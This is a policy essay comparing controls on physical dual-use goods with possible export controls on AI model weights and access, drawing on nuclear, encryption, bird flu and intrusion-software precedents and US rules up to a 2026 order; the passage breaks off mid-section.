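# Why controls on information goods differ from controls on physical dual-use goods

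## What physical controls do and how an AI model differs from a material

A dual-use good has both civilian uses and uses in weapons or attacks. Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and some ingredients of mustard gas and nerve agents also go into inks, plastics and flame retardants. Governments usually allow civilian trade in such goods but restrict who may hold them, in what quantity, and to whom the holder may pass them.

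Proposals to govern powerful AI models often borrow from these arrangements. For example, a minister might suggest treating a model like a controlled chemical by putting it on a list, requiring its holders to register, and sending inspectors. To judge whether that would work, the minister's advisers need to know what the chemical rules achieve in practice and which unstated physical facts about chemicals those rules depend on.

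### The jobs of a control regime

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses technical checks, called nuclear safeguards, to try to verify that states have not diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses or misused nuclear facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, requires member states to declare plants that handle certain chemicals with civilian uses and to open some of them to inspection. US rules cover the possession, use and transfer of dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium, the smallpox virus and ricin (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025).

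The three regimes differ a good deal in scope, but their officials do much the same jobs. They define which items and transfers the rules cover, make sure holders guard the items, keep count of them, license recipients, monitor how recipients use them, and try to recover any that are lost.

Controls must first define what they cover, because inspectors need to know what to look for. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses three lists, called schedules. *Controlled Chemicals*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, explains that the schedules are graded by both danger and civilian use. Schedule 1 chemicals have few or no peaceful uses, and no member state may possess more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas that is also used in water-based inks. Schedule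 3 covers chemicals that industry uses widely, such as phosgene, which was once used as a weapon and is now used to make plastics. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons, so an unlisted chemical can still be one. The US pathogen list has 63 agents and toxins, and officials review it at least every two years.

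Guarding and counting depend on each other. US inspectors, who sometimes arrive unannounced, check that each laboratory has measures against unauthorised access, theft and loss. The laboratory records the building, room and freezer where it stores an agent, and who took it out and when. Nuclear inspectors check measured stocks against records of what came in and went out. This is called material accountancy, and the IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* compares it to the audit of a bank.

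The US licensing rules followed a 1995 case in which a microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria after misrepresenting his reasons. A court convicted him of mail and wire fraud. Congress, worried that people could so easily obtain such organisms legally, passed a law in 1996 that required a list, registration and procedures for transfers. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, it added criteria for barring individuals. Today each person who works with a listed agent must first pass an FBI security risk assessment, and 230 organisations held a registration in 2024. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a similar idea to states. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows Schedule 2 chemicals to move only between member states. For the treaty's first three years, non-member states could still receive them if they certified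 the end use and end user and promised not to pass the chemicals on.

A licence means little unless someone checks what the recipient does next. To see whether a Schedule 2 plant has made anything undeclared, inspectors compare its production with the firm's declaration, read the firm's records and take samples. They give the state at least 48 hours' notice and normally stay no longer than 96 hours. At nuclear sites, seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The IAEA could hardly manage without them, since it has around 275 inspectors and a legal duty to apply safeguards for 190 states, according to an undated brochure.

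Physical controls also cover loss. Under the US regulation *Notification of theft, loss, or release*, a laboratory that discovers a theft must immediately tell law enforcement and the federal agency that oversees it, even if it has already recovered the material. Such a rule rests on the hope that the police can find the stolen vial and that finding it will resolve the problem.

The Federal Select Agent Program reports no confirmed theft from a registered organisation since 2003, when the rules took their present form. That is a good record, but it comes from the regulator itself and excludes thefts from unregistered holders and thefts that nobody noticed.

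### What a model is and how people reach it

In physical terms, the AI model a government would be trying to control is a very large file of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these numbers, called weights, as the parameters a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. The developer trains the model on vast quantities of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

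The finished weights and the code that runs them make up the working model. Running the model, called inference, means using the weights to compute an answer to a question. Inference leaves the weights unchanged, even after a million questions, whereas a factory that uses a chemical has less of it afterwards.

Developers can let other people use a model without giving them the file. Under hosted access, the provider keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents, and users send questions over a network, either through an application such as a chatbot or through a programming interface (API) that their own software can use. Some providers also let customers adjust a model for a particular task without giving them the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Anyone who does so can retrain the model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor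 its use. Bengio and colleagues point out that retraining makes the developer's safeguards easier to remove, and that nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual misusers, but a determined misuser can still find a copy saved or uploaded elsewhere.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases a theory of deployment on the distinction between a model as information and a model as a tool. The model is information because people can inspect, copy and share its file, and it is also a tool when run on a suitable computer. A developer can therefore let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between user and system. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, while controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping those limits by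 altering the model or building another like it. Usually, the provider hosts the model, decides who may use which capabilities, and can change or withdraw that access. OpenAI took this approach in its early arrangements for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It approved users, sorted applications into those it considered safe, those it forbade and those it would judge case by case, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules.

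A similar idea applies to some physical goods. Laboratories that print DNA to order give customers the product but not access to the printer, and they must screen orders so that nobody obtains the makings of a biological weapon.

Shevlane argues that a developer cannot easily publish part of a model and hold back the dangerous part, because recipients of practical know-how have either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft released without the last piece of code needed to produce text because it was worried about offensive output. Users could not run the chatbot until they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane adds two further problems with selective disclosure: the person who discloses information cannot later revoke it, and recipients can pass it on.

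### Cheap copies, expensive training

Economists call a good rival if one party's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A drum of solvent is both, because only one factory can consume it and its owner can lock it up. Model weights, by contrast, are non-rival, because a thousand firms can each run a full copy without leaving less for the others.

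Model weights are excludable while they stay on a well-guarded server, and the provider can sell the model's answers without giving customers the weights. Once the weights are public, exclusion depends largely on law. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with licence terms that restrict their use, but a licence does not stop a computer from running the file. Publication or theft can therefore make weights practically non-excludable within hours.

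Pathogens blur the contrast between physical materials and AI models. Bacteria multiply, so a thief can grow more from one tube, and taking a few cells from a culture may leave nothing visibly missing. In this respect, the anthrax bacterium is more like a computer file than plutonium is. But growing it still takes a laboratory, time and skill, and the thief has to carry the first sample out of the building.

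Near-zero copying cost applies only to a file that already exists. Producing that file through training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and running it takes chips and electricity for every answer. The chips are rival, meaning that processing time spent on one customer's question cannot also be used for another's. Someone who steals a set of weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run them.

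### Two firms, side by side

Under the treaty, a plant site must declare itself if it produced, processed or consumed more than a threshold amount of a chemical from part A of Schedule 2 in any of the previous three calendar years, or expects to in the next one. The threshold is 100 kg for most of these chemicals and 1 kg for those the treaty marks as needing special thresholds. Storage alone does not trigger the duty. The declaration gives the site's address, the quantities and the purposes, including the type of product the chemical goes into. For chemicals with the 100 kg threshold, a site that exceeds one tonne is also liable to inspection.

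Suppose a firm holds the weights of a model with one trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file is about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running the model takes more hardware, because the firm would need at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to keep all the weights in memory at once.

| | 100 kg of a listed chemical | A one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
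| Copying | A second 100 kg needs feedstock and a plant | A second copy needs a terabyte of storage |
| Recall | Police can seize the drums | Nobody can gather in every copy of a public file |
| Stock | A theft leaves less in the store | A theft can leave the original file untouched |
| Delivery | The user must receive the chemical | The user can receive answers and never the weights |
| Place of use | Wherever the chemical is | Anywhere with a network connection, if the provider allows it |

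### Learning from a comparison that fits badly

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) argues for keeping the comparison with nuclear technology despite these mismatches. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation for lessons about AI. The differences are well understood in these works: software is intangible, AI advances faster, private companies lead where states led early nuclear work, verification is harder, and no event has produced the kind of agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. Her central finding is that the comparison has uses that do not require the two fields to be alike. It provides concepts for describing rivalry between states and makes radical proposals thinkable. It also yields warnings, because researchers can learn from the differences by working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

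Hatz's best illustration is the recurring proposal for an "IAEA for AI". Most of the analyses she reviewed stress that the IAEA's approach suits AI poorly, because inspectors can monitor tangible material far more easily than software that spreads and changes quickly. That criticism led some authors to propose controls on the chips that train and run models, since chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. But Hatz also notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium, which gives off radiation, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

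Her sample probably makes the analogy look somewhat stronger than it is. She selected works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear field and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so writers who thought the exercise pointless were less likely to be included. She also offers no rule for telling which differences would make a borrowed policy fail and which are harmless. One way to tell is to ask what each part of a regime relies on. Counting relies on theft leaving a gap in the stock, and copying a file leaves none. Registration relies only on officials being able to identify the firm, which they can do whether it keeps drums or servers.

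## How earlier controls on information fared

Governments that control dangerous materials have usually tried to control the related knowledge too. US atomic energy law covers bomb designs as well as uranium, and export control lists generally cover both a listed machine and the technical data for making it. A bomb drawing is more like a file of model weights than a drum of solvent is, because a spy can copy it without taking the original. The closest precedents for controlling a model may therefore be the rules on drawings, computer code and research papers. Four of these have a long enough history to judge: the controls on nuclear weapon design, encryption, two papers on bird flu, and hacking tools.

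### The hydrogen bomb article

The broadest of these rules, in the US Atomic Energy Act, defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on their use to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. As Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'*, the government could stop a publication without showing that any official had ever classified the information or that anyone had leaked it. A private citizen could work something out from library books and find that it had been secret from the start. Lawyers call this the "born classified" or "born secret" doctrine.

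The government took the doctrine to court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works, using what he said was public information. The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials asked the magazine to remove the technical parts, and when it refused, the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) barred publication. As far as he knew, no US court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

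Warren accepted that some of the article's contents were already public, but he found that it took skill to pick out the relevant facts and assemble them correctly, and that nobody had published the result before. He also doubted that anyone could build a bomb from it without a large industry and a team of gifted scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. He worried that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, and he thought it was worth delaying such a country even if it would eventually succeed. He reasoned that later courts or legislators could repair the damage a wrongful ban would do to free speech, whereas a wrongful publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

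The ban lasted a little over six months. An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found technical reports on hydrogen bombs on open shelves in the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference databases, the government responded by reclassifying the reports and closing the library. It also classified a letter in which physicists had listed public sources of the supposed secret, and seven newspapers then printed it. A later opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), records the magazine's argument that the key concepts were now public and the injunction pointless. Warren kept the ban in place, partly through a secret opinion that the defendants never got to read. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v.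 Progressive Inc*, the government eventually gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979. No higher court ruled on the doctrine.

MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, judged that the lawsuit backfired. It drew attention to the article, came close to officially confirming some of Morland's guesses, and turned the collection of bomb information into a libertarian cause. The law let the government act against one magazine that had announced its plans, but keeping the secret also depended on everyone else staying quiet.

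Secrecy had also failed against spies. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet espionage against the wartime bomb project and concluded that key ideas about powerful AI would leak even under security as tight as Los Alamos had, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US State Department licensed exports of strong encryption software under the same regulations as missiles and tanks, because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

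The export rules depended largely on key length, since each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Officials readily approved exports of mass-market products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. American customers could buy 128-bit versions. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days, mostly using idle time on about 120 workstations.

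The rules also distinguished between paper and disks. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export the textbook *Applied Cryptography* but would need a licence to export a floppy disk containing source code printed in the book. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. It quickly spread abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the matter. Supporters of PGP made use of the distinction between paper and disks. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, and two years later volunteers in Europe scanned the printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into working software, creating an international edition that nobody had exported electronically.

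Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995, after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district judge held that source code is a form of speech, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it did. As with the hydrogen bomb article, the courts never settled the constitutional question.

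Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Anyone could post encryption source code online if they notified the government, and US export rules still exempt most published material. By 2000, foreign firms were selling strong encryption, American firms were complaining about lost sales, and online shopping needed secure connections. Those pressures probably did more to end the controls than Bernstein's lawsuit.

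The controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of a decade, even though any determined foreign user could get hold of PGP. They worked best on people who weren't trying to evade them. They still affected security in 2015, when researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, on web servers that still accepted the weak keys of the 1990s. An attacker could trick a modern browser and such a server into using one of these keys, and then break it.

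### The bird flu papers

During the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists warned Warren that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish. In 2011 two research teams submitted papers that looked like an example to some biosecurity experts. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

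The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. This advice was not binding. Since 1985, US policy had been to restrict federally funded basic research only by classifying it, and nobody had classified these experiments.

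The journals were willing to remove details from the papers if the government could get the full versions to scientists who needed them, such as those monitoring wild viruses for dangerous mutations. No such channel existed. Somebody would have had to choose the recipients in dozens of countries, bind them to secrecy and deal with anyone who broke it. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that this was not practical in the time available and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board considered revised versions and reversed its position, backing publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

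The Dutch government had a stronger legal tool. It treated Fouchier's manuscript as technical data about a listed pathogen and told him he needed an export licence to send it to *Science*, an American journal. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, and an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. The licence requirement gave officials real power over publication, but once they approved it, they had no say over who read the paper.

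Hosted access to a model gives its provider some of the control that the journals lacked. The provider can give a vaccine laboratory answers that it withholds from the public, and can change that decision later. It still has to decide which laboratories to trust, a problem nobody solved in 2012.

### Hacking tools

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, some 40 countries coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 the members added tools for "intrusion software" to their shared control list, mainly because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. The agreement is not binding, so each member has to write the list into its own law.

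The definition of intrusion software covers programs that evade or defeat a computer's defences and then extract data or make the machine carry out instructions from outside. Negotiators controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating such programs, and the technology for developing them. They decided not to control the programs themselves, since that might have applied to anyone carrying an infected laptop across a border.

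This technology turned out to include much of what defenders exchange every day. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often proves it is real by writing an exploit, a short piece of code that takes advantage of the flaw. The researcher sends the exploit and an explanation to the software's maker, who may be in another country. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, it received more than 200 comments, and many commenters complained that firms would need licences to report flaws or to discuss them with foreign colleagues. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal complications. The department shelved its draft, and the United States returned to the other members to renegotiate.

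In December 2017, the member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed that their control on technology for intrusion software would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. They also narrowed the related control on software. US rules based on the new text took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the member states adopted the original controls in December 2013.

The exemptions depend on why someone sends an exploit, which nobody can tell by looking at the file. A licensing office can manage this when it deals with a known company, and Italy did revoke the general export licence of the spyware firm Hacking Team in 2016. But a licence requirement only gives a government the chance to refuse. Israel, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but applies similar controls, licensed exports by NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware some customers used against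 journalists.

### Why leaked designs seldom became weapons

Warren counted five countries with a hydrogen bomb in 1979. By the late 1980s an illustrated coffee-table book discussed the design, yet in 1996 MacKenzie listed the same five as the only known owners, with Israel uncertain. India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested hydrogen bombs. If readers could have turned published designs straight into weapons, the number of countries with the bomb would probably have grown faster.

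One reason is that the materials stayed scarce. Building the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, took a workforce that peaked at 45,000. A country with a perfect bomb design still needed a project on that scale, or a supplier willing to break the rules.

Another reason is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not convey. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who developed the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that such skill is crucial to making nuclear weapons, so if the world stopped designing them for long enough, later designers would partly have to reinvent them.

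The wartime physicists badly underestimated how much work it would take to design an atomic bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, thought at first that about six physicists could handle the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that physics textbooks did not cover.

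Countries that obtained knowledge of how to build an atomic bomb still needed years of work to build one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, said they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had about twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and who wrote a manual from memory, but the country still took five years to build a bomb. US officials said China later gave Pakistan a proven design, but Pakistan apparently still spent several years learning to make it work.

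These timetables are weaker evidence than they look, as MacKenzie and Spinardi admit. Each country was also building an industry to make plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by Dennis, describes a case that comes closer to separating design from the production of material. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down and, unlike foreign programmes, could draw on the national stock of nuclear material. Their first two tests fizzled, and one failed to knock down the tower that held the device. This is not a clean experiment either, because the Livermore designers had deliberately chosen new designs and materials.

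Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure but does not stop it. The barrier can also shrink. He gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. It once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could get it to work, but it is now built into machines that any laboratory can buy. Much of the equipment and computing that early bomb designers had to create is also on sale. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991, despite lavish purchases, showed that skill still mattered, but they would not rule out people with little skill making a crude weapon if nuclear material went on sale.

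Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in weapons proliferation, found a similar pattern in biology. Her 2014 book draws on the US, Soviet, Iraqi and South African bioweapons programmes and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. She argues, according to *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015), that acquiring pathogens and equipment matters much less than later producing an agent in quantity and turning it into a usable weapon. Her earlier paper, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, adds that management and organisation often decide whether a programme succeeds, and that secrecy hurts because it stops staff from learning from one another. If she is right, forcing a programme to hide is useful even when inspectors never find it. But biological skills may be getting easier to acquire. The Nature editorial *The trouble with replication* reported that British researchers saw experience with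 nuclear weapons eroding for lack of tests, and biology moving in the opposite direction.

### What a stolen model leaves the thief to learn

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can store, copy and transfer by impersonal means, such as computer files. Model weights fit that definition, and so did Fuchs's drawings. But Soviet engineers still had to build the bomb that the drawings described, whereas the weights are already the finished model. Developers use a great deal of tacit skill in training, for instance when they choose data or rescue a failing run. Someone who steals the weights benefits from that skill without having to learn it.

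The thief still needs chips and engineers who know how to run a large model, but many ordinary software companies have such engineers. Training a better successor would be much harder, so the thief might fall behind until the next theft. That might help the developer keep its lead, but it would not reduce the risks from the stolen model. The skill barrier that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons is therefore a good deal weaker for a stolen model.

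Whether a lack of skill still keeps people from doing harm with a model depends on the task. Growing a pathogen takes practice at a laboratory bench, and Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI does not remove this barrier because new tools demand new expertise of their own, according to a January 2024 summary from George Mason University. That reasoning is historical and models have improved since, though researchers have now run a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices. Unlike a stolen manual, a model can also provide some of the help an experienced colleague would, because a person whose experiment fails can describe what happened and ask what to try next. Breaking into a computer network, by contrast, requires no bench work, and if a model can find the flaw, write the exploit and run it, its user may not need to learn anything.

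Guarding a model's weights also does not hide the fact that someone has built the model. MacKenzie and Spinardi think that knowing the bomb could be built helped nuclear weapons spread. The bombings of 1945 helped turn a modest Soviet research effort into a national priority, and Britain's test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build the bomb. A company that sells access to a model similarly shows its competitors that such a model can be built.

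### Encryption or centrifuges

People who oppose limits on open-weight models sometimes argue that the models resemble encryption software more than uranium centrifuges. Centrifuges are precision machines that inspectors can find and count, whereas a model, like the encryption program PGP, is a file that crosses borders in minutes, has millions of legitimate users and soon has foreign competitors. On this view, limits would probably repeat the result of US encryption controls in the 1990s, inconveniencing American companies and citizens while people elsewhere download substitutes.

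Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a version of this argument without relying on encryption. He thinks that no single country can contain open-weight models, and that limits on them would push users towards foreign providers and unmonitored informal channels. His main example is DeepSeek R1, a capable open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite US limits on chip exports. He also cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This is useful evidence that people get around hardware export controls and workplace bans, but it doesn't measure what happens when a government stops developers from publishing weights.

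The comparison between encryption software and AI models seems right about how a published file spreads. It is much less convincing about harm, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it. A criminal could use PGP to hide a plan from the police, which was a real harm, but PGP did not help carry it out. When the export rules weakened encryption, they exposed ordinary users to eavesdroppers. An AI model that can help somebody attack a hospital's computers endangers people who have never used it, so the failure of a control could lead to much more harm than it did in the 1990s.

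Defenders need that same model to find and fix the hospital's flaws first, so its potential for harm is closer to that of the hacking tools on the Wassenaar list than to that of encryption or centrifuges. A broad restriction would hurt defenders, as the original Wassenaar wording did, while an exemption for defensive work would require someone to judge each user's intent. A hosting provider is better placed to do this than a customs officer, because it can see the requests and cut off a user who turns out to have lied. It loses this advantage if it publishes the weights, because users can then run the model elsewhere.

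The costs of production differ as well. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely on his own, and every industrial country had capable mathematicians, so the government had little hope of preventing foreign alternatives. Few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model from scratch. A government that wants to keep a dangerous model off the internet therefore has only a few firms to deal with before release, although some are in other countries. Once one of those firms publishes a comparable model, officials face the same problem as the prosecutors who investigated Zimmermann, whose program was already abroad.

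## Deciding which item and which transfer a rule covers

Phil Karn's textbook and floppy disk held the same encryption code, but only the disk needed an export licence. Rules produce results like this when they name something other than what officials are worried about. Anyone writing an export rule for AI models has to name an item and define what counts as transferring it, and both are harder to do for a model than for a chemical.

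### How a physical list works

An entry on a chemical control list usually gives a name, a threshold and an event that triggers a duty. The name thiodiglycol refers to one molecule, and a laboratory can test whether a drum contains it. Thresholds exclude small or weak amounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets them by weight, while nuclear rules also use purity and class uranium as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is the isotope uranium-235. The event is often a shipment across a border, where a customs officer can stop the lorry and open the drum.

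Chemists can try to evade a list of controlled chemicals by altering a molecule slightly. The Chemical Weapons Convention's drafters expected this, so Schedule 1 covers sarin and its close relatives by describing a family of molecules. This works because chemists can define a molecule's structure exactly.

Export control lists also cover software and technical information, but mostly by tying them to a listed item. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, lists generally cover software if it was specially designed or modified to develop, produce or use a listed item. They cover technical information only if it is required to achieve the performance that makes the item controlled. Guidance code for a listed missile easily qualifies. A general-purpose AI model, which can draft a contract or find a flaw in a program, isn't required for any particular item on the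 list. The US definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from at least 1996, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### Weights, models, access or purpose

A rule written for AI could name the weights, a particular model, access to a model, or the purpose for which somebody uses it.

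| What the rule names | What counts as a transfer | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sending the file | A sale of the file, or a copy on a foreign server | Foreign users of a hosted model |
| A model, by name or capability | Whatever the rule specifies | The listed model, in any form the rule describes | Successors and rival models that officials have not listed |
| Access | Letting someone use the model | Hosted use from anywhere | People who run their own copy |
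| Purpose | Supplying or helping a banned use | Unlisted models as well as listed ones | Uses the supplier doesn't know about |

Weights are the part of a model most like a physical item. A developer knows when it is sending them, and a licence can set conditions on how the recipient stores them. It is harder to say when two files are the same item. A recipient can fine-tune a model, meaning train it a little further for some task, which changes the numbers that make up the weights. The recipient can also compress the model by storing each number less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the one-terabyte model described earlier would shrink to half a terabyte and might still work nearly as well. An inspector who compared files byte by byte would not match either the fine-tuned or the compressed copy to the original.

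Officials can avoid this problem by defining the item by how much training went into it, since a fine-tuned or compressed copy includes all the original's training. But an inspector can't determine that amount from the file. It appears only in the developer's records, whereas a laboratory can measure the uranium-235 in a sample without trusting the seller. The definition may also miss a distilled copy, which is a new model trained on the original's answers, because it can gain some of the original's capability with much less training.

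Listing a model by name is simpler, but the list goes out of date when the developer releases another model. Officials could instead list a capability, such as finding unknown flaws in software and writing exploits for them, but they would then have to decide whether it matters that other models can do the same. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two approaches. The government could control a model only if it materially adds to what an adversary could already do (an incremental-risk approach), or it could control any model with the sensitive capability, even if similar models are widely available (a capability-based approach).

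Hoefer thinks that the capability-based approach is easier to run because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, and that agencies may favour it for that reason even if it is the worse policy. It could also cover nearly every leading model. Its defenders reply that by the time officials can prove a capability is new, it may have spread too far to recall. This dispute is rarely as sharp for chemical regulators, because a buyer who already has a tonne of a precursor can make more weapons with a second, while another copy of a freely available model may add almost nothing.

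### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States added the weights of advanced AI models to its control list in January 2025. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mainly with advanced chips but also created an entry for weights, numbered 4E091. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations (individual computer calculations). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, used training compute as a proxy for capability. The threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry covered no existing model.

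A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. One exception would have let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, receive weights without a licence. They would have had to store the weights in a facility that met set security standards and was outside the arms-embargoed countries. Officials would have presumptively refused applications to supply anyone else. The rule would also have covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US controls, so a foreign developer could not have avoided the rule simply by training at home.

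When a firm trained an open-weight model further and kept the result private, BIS's rule controlled the new model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. If the open-weight model had taken 10^26 operations to train, another 10^25 would leave the new model outside the rule, while another 10^26 would bring it in. This gives developers a clear line, but the amount of training is a poor guide to what the training changed, since a developer can remove a model's safeguards with far less training than the threshold.

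The entry exempted all open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than needed to match the best open-weight model, so the effective threshold would rise as open-weight models improved.

Under these exemptions, a developer would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to one Brazilian company, and officials would probably have refused it. The developer could have posted the same file for the whole world to download without a licence. Chemical lists have no such gap. Thiodiglycol stays on its schedule however many people own some, and a manufacturer can't escape the rules by giving it away to everyone.

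The general US exemption for published material is much older than the Diffusion Rule and exists partly to protect free speech. SIPRI reports that control lists generally exempt software and information in the public domain. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that open-weight models are exempt because nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

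There is good reason not to license copies of a file that is already public. The case for exempting the decision to publish is weaker, because until then one developer holds the file and can still keep it private. To control that decision, a government would have to require a license to publish. In the United States, this would probably revive the argument over prior restraint that Daniel Bernstein raised about encryption.

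Accounts of when the Diffusion Rule ended differ because the government announced its end 18 months before it changed the regulations. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the department was rescinding it. More precisely, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS planned to revoke the rule and told its officers not to enforce it in the meantime. The formal repeal came in a later rule, mainly about rented chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

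The entry for model weights therefore stayed in the regulations for 22 months without enforcement, and nobody learned from it whether a compute threshold works in practice.

### The order of 12 June 2026

During that period the government restricted two AI models by another route. On 12 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic received a letter about its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence to export or re-export either model, or to transfer it within a country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff.

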